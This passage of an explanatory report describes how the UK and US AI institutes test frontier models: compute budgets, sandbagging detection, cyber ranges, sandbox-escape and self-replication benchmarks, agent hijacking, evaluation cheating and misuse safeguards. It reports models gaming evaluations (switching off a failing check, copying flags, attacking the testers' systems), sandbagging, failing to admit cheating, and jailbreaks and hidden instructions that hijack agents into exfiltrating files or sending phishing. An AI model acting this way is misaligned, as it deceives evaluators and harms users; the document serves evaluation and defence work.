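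The second aim is to share knowledge within the institute. Researchers report their results in a common format and include the changes that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The third aim is craftsmanship. Researchers should fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. Trying every technique conflicts somewhat with the first aim, because it can lead researchers to over-tune prompts, a problem the International Network later warned about.

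AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in how well they can build an agent, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can buy. A test with basic prompts and a small budget roughly models an amateur, while one with specialist tools and weeks of tuning comes closer to modelling a state agency.

The institute thinks elicitation may also help with forecasting. If specialists can get an ability out of today's model only after a lot of work, a later model may show it with little effort. In July 2025 this was an area of interest rather than an established method.

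### Ten attempts instead of one

Testers can also let a model try a task more than once. "Pass@k" is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI staff call pass rates the main statistics the institute reports from its pre-deployment tests.

If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a server on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). A tester who allowed only one attempt would therefore underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who had time to try repeatedly.

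Real attempts aren't independent. They share the same model, instructions and software, so whatever defeats the first attempt will often defeat the others. An agent would also average 10% if it always broke into one particular server out of ten and never into the other nine, and ten attempts at each would leave its score at 10%. If it had a 20% chance on half the servers and none on the rest, the average would still be 10%, but ten attempts at each would raise the score to about 45% (half of 1 − 0.8^10). Testers therefore have to run the extra attempts, since they can't calculate the result from the average.

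Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell when one has succeeded. A hacker can see when a break-in has worked, but someone with ten different sets of laboratory instructions may have to try them all to find out which is right.

### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. In the Network's hacking tests of mid-2025, doubling the limit made almost no difference. Much larger increases made a clear difference with newer models.

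*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by UK AISI in March 2026, describes an experiment that AISI ran with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation used some of its own private hacking tasks to test models from November 2025 and models from before then. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the agent's earlier work, so that the agent could keep track of a long attempt without exceeding the amount of text the model could handle at once.

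The newer models gained more from the extra budget than the older ones, and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds between five and six points.

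The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10. At that rate, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in a later study's hacking set, would cost about $3,550 per model. A government can afford that, though more models, harder tasks and larger budgets all raise the bill.

Irregular proposed choosing the budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly pays for attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop when modelling a criminal who wants a profit. But an intelligence service may pay ten times as much for one important success, so a test that stops there could understate what such an attacker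 could do.

The experiment had too few attempts to give precise success rates, and it covered only hacking. By June, UK AISI had broadened the work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused results from two of the institute's hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

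In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times what these benchmarks typically allow. Each model made five attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the software reported whether each answer was correct, while in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The researchers deliberately kept the methods simple, so tuning an agent for each benchmark could probably have produced higher scores.

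Scores on mathematics, command-line tasks and expert-knowledge questions kept rising well beyond the usual computing budgets, but on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The institute suggests this is because extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. If that is right, larger budgets may matter less for laboratory advice than for hacking, but the study had no laboratory test.

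McFadyen and colleagues found that telling a model whether it was right helped most on the expert-knowledge questions and one of the software benchmarks. A real user rarely has anyone to check each answer, so for the expert-knowledge questions, the results without feedback better indicate how well a model would do in practice. For hacking, the feedback is realistic because an intruder can see whether the attack has worked.

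The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI's mid-2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, reports the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

| Model | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Estimate for the current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

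For models from the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time for task length by more than a third (1 − 1/1.6 ≈ 0.38). The institute's earlier estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months came from tests with 2.5 million tokens, so it probably understated how fast these abilities were growing.

A fixed token budget distorts these estimates because it cuts off the longest tasks first. In hacking and software engineering, a model needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. The institute's round figures, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, suggest a steeper rise than its formula does. An expert would take about 20 hours to attack one of the institute's simulated company networks, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million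 tokens.

AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how the results change between them. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is a lower bound on its ability. The institute is also looking for the smallest budget that gives a reliable result, and for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones. Results on individual tasks will be hard to predict, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

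### Models that hold back

More tokens and better prompts may not help if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging threatens every capability test because it produces the same low score as a real lack of ability. A model that recognised a hacking test could fail it on purpose, and the developer might then release it with too few safeguards.

Hidden underperformance can occur even in a model that isn't scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer could cause it by accident, through a superficial attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, or deliberately, by training the model to underperform in order to fool evaluators.

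UK AISI studied whether testers could tell when a model was sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, which it published in December 2025, gives the results of a contest covering ten detection methods. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and their better scores with the password proved that they still had the ability. The other three were decoys, with odd behaviours that didn't affect their scores. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first had trained any of the five.

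In the first round, the detectors read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest decoys as sandbaggers. In the second round they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Calling all five models honest would have given three correct answers.

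Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. When the detectors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the kind of question it was failing, the model recovered its full performance. One example can't teach a model much chemistry, so a big jump in score suggests that the ability was already there. But the decoys' scores sometimes rose too, so the method produced false accusations. A tester who only needs the model's full score can accept that, and Taylor and colleagues recommended this kind of training as a precaution for now.

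The method may not work as well outside the contest. Every model came from the same base model, and the researchers warned that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. The tests also had clear right answers. Someone with secret knowledge might have to write the example for a question about weapons, and nobody could write one for a task beyond any expert's ability.

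### A British team and American guidance

The British institute created a dedicated team for elicitation research. The American institute has done elicitation as part of its tests, including its testing of o1, and has advised developers to do it too.

The American institute's public plans put more weight on measurement problems other than elicitation. NIST's examples of its work on measurement science are automated scoring, the statistical validity of benchmarks and the estimation of uncertainty. Its guidance also aims to give outside evaluators common methods. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on a draft that covers both language models and agents. The Network later built on that draft. In the published record, the American institute therefore treats elicitation mainly as a step in running a good test, though it may do more elicitation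 in its work with the security agencies.

### Comparing people with and without a model

Elicitation shows what a model can do when specialists run it. An uplift study measures how much the model helps other users by comparing them with people who have only the web. In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign volunteers with similar skills to the two groups and give everyone the same task and the same amount of time. Graders then mark the work without knowing which group each volunteer was in. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck is probably due to the model.

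The result depends heavily on the comparison group. If the second group had no web access, the measured benefit of the model would include information that anyone could look up. The result also depends on the version of the model, since a study of the public version measures the effect of its refusals along with its ability.

Low uplift may also be due more to the volunteers than to the model, since beginners may write poor prompts and give up early. Someone who had practised with the model for a month might gain much more, so a result from an afternoon's work doesn't show what a patient attacker could do.

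In UK AISI's expert probing, specialists instead record how little help a model needs. As models need less help, the user's own skill matters less, and the two kinds of test should give more similar results.

How much the institute's virus result matters in practice depends on how well people do without AI. The model raised the odds of writing feasible instructions 4.7-fold, so if 1% of people would have succeeded anyway, about 4.5% would succeed with the model.

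The AI Security Institute planned to study hacking by giving volunteers a model to use, but for crime it planned only to compare the models' own work with that of people using web search. That comparison is cheaper, but it doesn't test whether a person could understand the model's answer and act on it.

### Uplift at work

Governments also want to know how much AI helps people with legitimate work. In February 2026, AISI published a pilot study of worker productivity on common tasks, which it ran with the British government's new Future of Work Unit.

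NIST also uses the word "uplift" for this. Its plans for the American institute include studies of productivity uplift across a range of tasks. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets researchers analyse data that its owners want to keep private. NIST expected work under the agreement to inform voluntary standards on measuring "workforce or productivity uplift". NIST's open questions include how to define and measure AI-driven productivity.

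On 24 November 2026, the US institute, by then called CAISSI, published a first draft of the guidance document NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Its title refers to uplift in general, not just help with weapons or hacking. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments, so the practices may still change. The American draft covers how to evaluate uplift, while Britain has so far mainly contributed results from its own experiments.

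Studies of misuse and productivity can both assign participants at random, but they can't always measure the same kind of outcome. A productivity study can observe an office worker finishing a real report, while a misuse study has to use substitute tasks, such as written plans or harmless laboratory work.

Studies of dangerous uplift and studies of office work also need different statistics. An employer mostly cares about the average worker, while a security official worries about the few people who might succeed at a dangerous task. Suppose none of 100 beginners completes such a task using only the web, while two out of another 100 complete it with AI. The average has barely changed, but the official would want to know whether the AI made those two successes possible. In groups of that size, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a study of rare but serious uplift may need far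 more volunteers than a study of office work.

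## How do the institutes test AI agents?

An agent can run hundreds of commands before it finishes a task, and one early mistake may ruin the result. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from errors would finish a 32-step task about 3% of the time (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). At 96% per step, it would finish about 27% of the time. A test of single steps could easily miss that difference.

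Testers also have to build an environment for the agent to work in, such as a simulated company network or a fake inbox. A fault in this environment can make a task impossible or give away the answer. The agent's tools make this worse because, as CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* points out, an agent that can write and run code has many ways to reach a result that the test's designers never intended.

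The software around the model, called the scaffold, also affects the score. AISI used a public set of software bugs to compare the best models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outsiders had built. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, though that may only mean the test had become too easy.

### The British instruments

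UK AISI runs its tests on Inspect, which it released as open-source software in April 2024. Testers use Inspect to write prompts, connect tools, run multi-turn exchanges and have another model grade the outcome. In August 2025 AISI added a toolkit for sandboxes, which are computing environments where an agent can run commands without reaching other systems. The American institute has adapted some of its tests to run on Inspect.

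Agents can learn more from a sandbox than testers intend. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. An agent that can do this may also be able to tell that it is being tested. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

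RepliBench, from spring 2025, tests skills that a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining its own weights, finding a computer to run them on, installing itself there and continuing to run. Testing these skills separately is safer than having a model attempt the whole process, and it shows which skills the model still lacks. But a model that passes every test might still fail to combine the skills, as happened with plasmid design. The rise from 5% to 60% on AISI's simplified self-replication tasks is therefore evidence that models are gaining the necessary skills, but it doesn't show that a model could already escape.

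Cyber ranges test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, rather than exploit one weakness to find one flag. The agent has to move through a network of many machines, using what it learns on one to get into the next.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. An agent that completes only some of the steps gets partial credit. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

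### The range results of 2026

In March 2026 UK AISI published results for seven models on the two ranges. None of them completed either one.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

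Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones a few weeks later. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a company can't keep a model from becoming good at hacking just by leaving hacking out of its training.

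In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training, was the first to complete both ranges.

| Model | Published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier models | March 2026 | Not completed | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
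| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the increase from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. That checkpoint came without a new product name, so a government that tests only at each launch could miss a real change.

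By late October 2026, AISI had not published a blog post devoted to a later closed model's range results. According to AISI, the leading open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

UK AISI estimates the doubling time from its larger set of narrow hacking tasks. Staff use a model's success rates across the set to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in an expert's working time) that it would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Staff then fit an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date.

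This gave a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, counting from late 2024. To check whether any single model was driving the February estimate, AISI left models out one at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that uses the same approach for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. For hacking, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten professional security experts for comparison.

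The estimates agree well enough to rule out slow progress. They are less useful for the newest models, because the tasks have become too easy. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small budget, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The tasks can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the hardest of them. Both models clearly exceeded the earlier trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether they had started a faster one.

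The human times are also uncertain. Experts attempted just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and the rest of the times are estimates.

### Agents that work for the wrong person

The British ranges measure what an attacker could do with an agent, while the American institute has put more emphasis on attacks against other people's agents. An agent takes in its user's instructions and the data it reads as one stream of text, so it may obey a command that a stranger has hidden in an email.

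CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments that the institute published in January 2025, when it was still called US AISI. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Each scenario combines a legitimate task with a hidden instruction, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to hijacking at the time.

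The staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added three kinds of attack, all of which frequently worked. One made the agent download and run an untrusted program, another made it send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and the third made it email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

Next, American and British red teamers wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so the result didn't depend on tuning the attacks to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one, so testing with only the existing attacks would have greatly understated how easily the agent could be hijacked. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the red teamers hadn't designed them for.

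CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately, because an average doesn't show how much they differ. Sending a harmless email to a stranger matters far less than stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, so some attacks still failed after 25 attempts.

In February 2026 the institute began a wider programme on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for public comments on agent security by 9 March and, by 2 April, on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. CAISI planned to hold sessions, starting in April, on barriers to the use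 of AI in particular sectors.

Testing is a small part of this initiative, whose stated purpose is to get people to adopt agents with confidence and to secure American dominance of the technology. Testing for hijacking fits that purpose, because a company has good reason not to give an agent access to its email and bank account if a stranger can take control of it. British staff also helped write the hijacking attacks, and UK AISI later offered a public bounty for new ones.

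### Getting the flag without the break-in

An agent can also mislead its testers by cheating. Suppose an agent captures six of the ten flags in the dummy-server test, four by breaking in and two by reading them in a configuration file that the tester left within reach. Its score should be four, but testers who missed the cheating would record six, which is 50% too high. They would also rank it above a better hacker that broke into five servers without cheating.

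Something similar happened at the American institute, CAISI, where agents found the answer to a hacking challenge in a configuration file. NIST published CAISI's study of such cheating in December 2025. The staff built an AI tool to search the records of old tests and checked by hand each successful case it found. They divided cheating into two types. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

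In one of CAISI's examples, GPT-5 searched the web for a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and copied the flag. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a software check fail, but it switched off the check instead. In a third, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

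UK AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute examined tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, including GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs.

| | CAISI, December 2025 | UK AISI, July 2026 |
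|---|---|---|
| What counts as cheating | Solving a task in a way that makes the measurement invalid | Taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut |
| Tests | Three hacking and coding benchmarks | The institute's own hacking tests |
| What the staff counted | Successful cheating | Attempts |
| Result | 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and type | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs |

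The British rates are higher, but this doesn't show that cheating became more common between the two studies. The institutes tested different models on different tasks, and many attempts fail. CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes. On one benchmark, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a flag, but none guessed correctly. Both sets of figures are lower bounds, since the AI tools may have missed some cases.

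Even the low cheating rates that CAISI found can matter, because the cheating was concentrated in a few faulty tasks. CAISI found the highest rate on a benchmark with 15 tasks, where several models had found the same loopholes. On a benchmark of that size, one faulty task can change a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

Whether more capable models cheat more is unclear. AISI found no such trend and suspects that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's ability. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models versions of common tests that were impossible to solve honestly. In that experiment, more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings could be right, since a model that can solve a task honestly has less need for a shortcut.

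An impossible task also led to the most alarming case in the British study. Staff had mistakenly set up a hacking test with no solution. The model kept looking for one, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

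### Reading the transcripts

Both institutes read transcripts because scores alone can't show any of this. A transcript records the agent's instructions, its comments, and each command it ran with the output. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that a round of testing produces thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. People can't read them all closely, and spot checks often miss rare behaviour.

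CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how its staff used AI models to do most of the transcript reading. Their first AI reviewer marked too much as possible cheating, for instance every internet search. People checked what it marked and used its mistakes to tighten its instructions. The reviewer improved a good deal when staff gave it each task's intended solution, because hackers in capture-the-flag exercises can legitimately find a flag in many odd places. Staff also had several models review the same transcript, so that one model's errors mattered less.

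In early 2026 the two institutes and other evaluators wrote a joint paper on these methods, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The joint paper's case studies use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI built with the software developer Meridian Labs. Evaluators can use it to look for cheating, faulty test environments, refusals, and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. AISI notes that bugs and refusals can hide an agent's abilities, so transcript analysis can lead evaluators to raise a score as well as lower it.

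Asking the model whether it cheated is much easier but unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI couldn't check the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for this because it didn't have full access to it.

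Once testers find a cheated run, they have to decide how to score it. In the dummy-server example, counting the two cheated flags as failures gives four out of ten, or 40%. Leaving those two servers out gives four out of eight, or 50%. Neither score shows whether the agent could have broken into those servers without cheating. To find out, testers have to remove the file and run the test again.

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and lets agents in hacking tests install software but visit only approved websites. It also rewrote its instructions so that agents told to exploit a particular flaw know in advance that crashing the server some other way counts as failure. Rules can also be too strict. A human hacker would look things up, so an agent without internet access might score below what it could do in reality. One of CAISI's old rules banned agents from looking up any further information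 about a flaw, even though staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download the vulnerable program and study it.

UK AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. That is reassuring about the range results. But manual review takes time, which testers often lack before a release, and AISI expects that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

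### Networks that nobody defends

Even without cheating, a model might complete a range and still fail against a real company. The British ranges have no security staff watching the network, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Agents also start with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of hacking ability should include active defenders.

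Defenders could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder at each of the 32 steps, an agent would get through unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19), so a success rate of 60% on the undefended range would fall to about 12%. A real agent might do better by trying to avoid detection, which it has no reason to do on the current ranges.

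AISI largely accepts the objection. It claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once the model had access, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. The narrower claim still matters because many organisations neglect basic security. The institute also planned new ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. It needs these partly because undefended ranges will soon be so easy that they won't distinguish between the best models.

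Other features of the tests make agents look less capable than they could be in a real attack. AISI uses simple scaffolds, and the models were still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit on the ranges. A well-funded attacker could give an agent better tools and more computing power. Nobody knows whether this underestimate outweighs, or even cancels out, the overestimate from testing without defenders.

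UK AISI has also tried models on a real system. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes how the institute used them to look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform. This avoids relying on an artificial network, but it tests how well a model helps a defender, not whether it could evade one.

The American hijacking study has a similar gap, since CAISI left testing the available defences against the new attacks to future work. Monitoring can catch agents. When some of the agents in a British test began acting against real targets in July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems, according to AISI's *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). By late October, AISI's blog had no post devoted to results from a defended range.

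## How do the institutes test safeguards against misuse?

If a model can't help anyone attack a network or make a weapon, its developer can release it without worrying much about who will use it. Once tests show that it can, the developer has to show that its safeguards will stop people from getting that help. Test results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the leading models can help with hacking and probably with some dangerous biology, so preventing misuse now depends heavily on whether their safeguards work.

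Institutes have to test safeguards separately from ability, because more capable models aren't automatically better protected. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The amount of work a company had put into its defences mattered most.

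### Five steps for developers

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) recommends a five-step procedure for developers. The developer begins by turning its own policy into a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Testers can then show whether the safeguards fail to meet the requirement. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind.

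Next, the developer lists its safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful answers, while others keep dangerous people from using the system at all. The list should also include whatever keeps these defences working as new attacks appear. The procedure doesn't cover security against theft of the model.

The developer then gathers evidence, for instance by having a red team attack the safeguards or by running a fixed set of harmful requests. AISI wants third parties either to collect evidence themselves or to review what the developer has collected. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular retesting, since a safeguard that works at release may fail once someone publishes a new jailbreak. Finally, the developer decides whether both the evidence and the plan are sufficient and records its reasons.

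The five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. A developer could follow all of them and still not know whether a safeguard that takes a red team ten hours to beat is adequate.

### Turning hours into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way a developer could argue that the expected extra harm from its model stays below a threshold. The hypothetical model could help a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause some large-scale harm. The team included UK AISI staff and researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

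The imaginary developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests, filters both questions and answers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

To test the safeguards, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each red team member spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they get answered. It grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. Actually banning red team members would keep interrupting the test, so the developer adds a time penalty instead. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

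The developer then estimates how much this delay reduces a novice's chance of success. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, with or without safeguards. With safeguards, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer. Suppose that without them, a novice making five requests a day would have a 10% chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes 40 more days, the novice reaches 10% only on day 60, and a novice who gives up after a month does not reach it.

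To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long novices are likely to persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. It subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. (The printed formula for that last term uses the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a worst case in which the safeguards suddenly stopped working altogether. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to learn to use the model. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues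 left that problem open.

The method's weakest part is its inputs, because experts have to estimate how many people will attempt misuse, how long they'll persist and how much damage they'd do. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The developer must also show that the model could push the risk over the threshold only by helping novices. That would be hard to defend for a model that can take over a simulated company network, since skilled criminals could use it too.

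The argument also depends on models behaving the same way in tests as in use. In May 2025 the team thought models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would have to recheck this for every new model.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that thresholds for safeguard effectiveness would make decisions about model release more transparent. This is similar to AISI's earlier plan for capability thresholds. However, the paper's safety case lets the developer choose the threshold, so a company could pass by tolerating more risk.

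### Agents that accept harmful jobs

Early tests of safeguards mostly involved asking chatbots harmful questions. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks. The team, from UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI, wrote 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism, and added variations to bring the total to 440.

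In one task, the user tells the agent to find someone who makes fake passports and email them an order. The websites and email are simulated, so nothing reaches a real forger. The agent gets partial credit for each step it completes correctly, such as writing to the right address. Each task also has a harmless version, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows whether a low score on the harmful version comes from refusal or inability.

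The table gives results for three of the 15 models, all long out of date. The jailbreak was a single template the researchers adapted from one for chatbots.

| Model | Refused, no jailbreak | Harm score, no jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

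Mistral's model complied with most harmful requests even without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the jailbreak removed most of the protection without making the agent less competent. On tasks it didn't refuse, it scored about 82% on both the harmful tasks with the jailbreak and the harmless tasks. Some jailbreaks get a model to comply but make it less competent, and therefore less useful to a criminal.

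A short instruction to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5%, but made almost no difference to Mistral's. The researchers hadn't adapted their jailbreak template to the instruction, so an attacker who knew about it might have got around it.

The tasks are fairly easy and only in English, and the simulated user sends just one message. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore treat a high score as a sign of weak refusals, not as proof that an agent could commit the crime.

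### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's December 2025 Trends Report covers stronger attacks by experts. AISI's staff found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The report's best-known figure on safeguards is a fortyfold increase in the effort needed to break them. It comes from tests of two leading systems, which AISI doesn't name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find and exploit an already public weakness in the earlier system, but needed over seven hours and a new jailbreak to get past the later one's safeguards. Both tests covered only requests related to biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

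MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) misreads the figure as a change over two years for models in general. The error matters because progress was very uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Even on well-defended systems, AISI often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse, and a few harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

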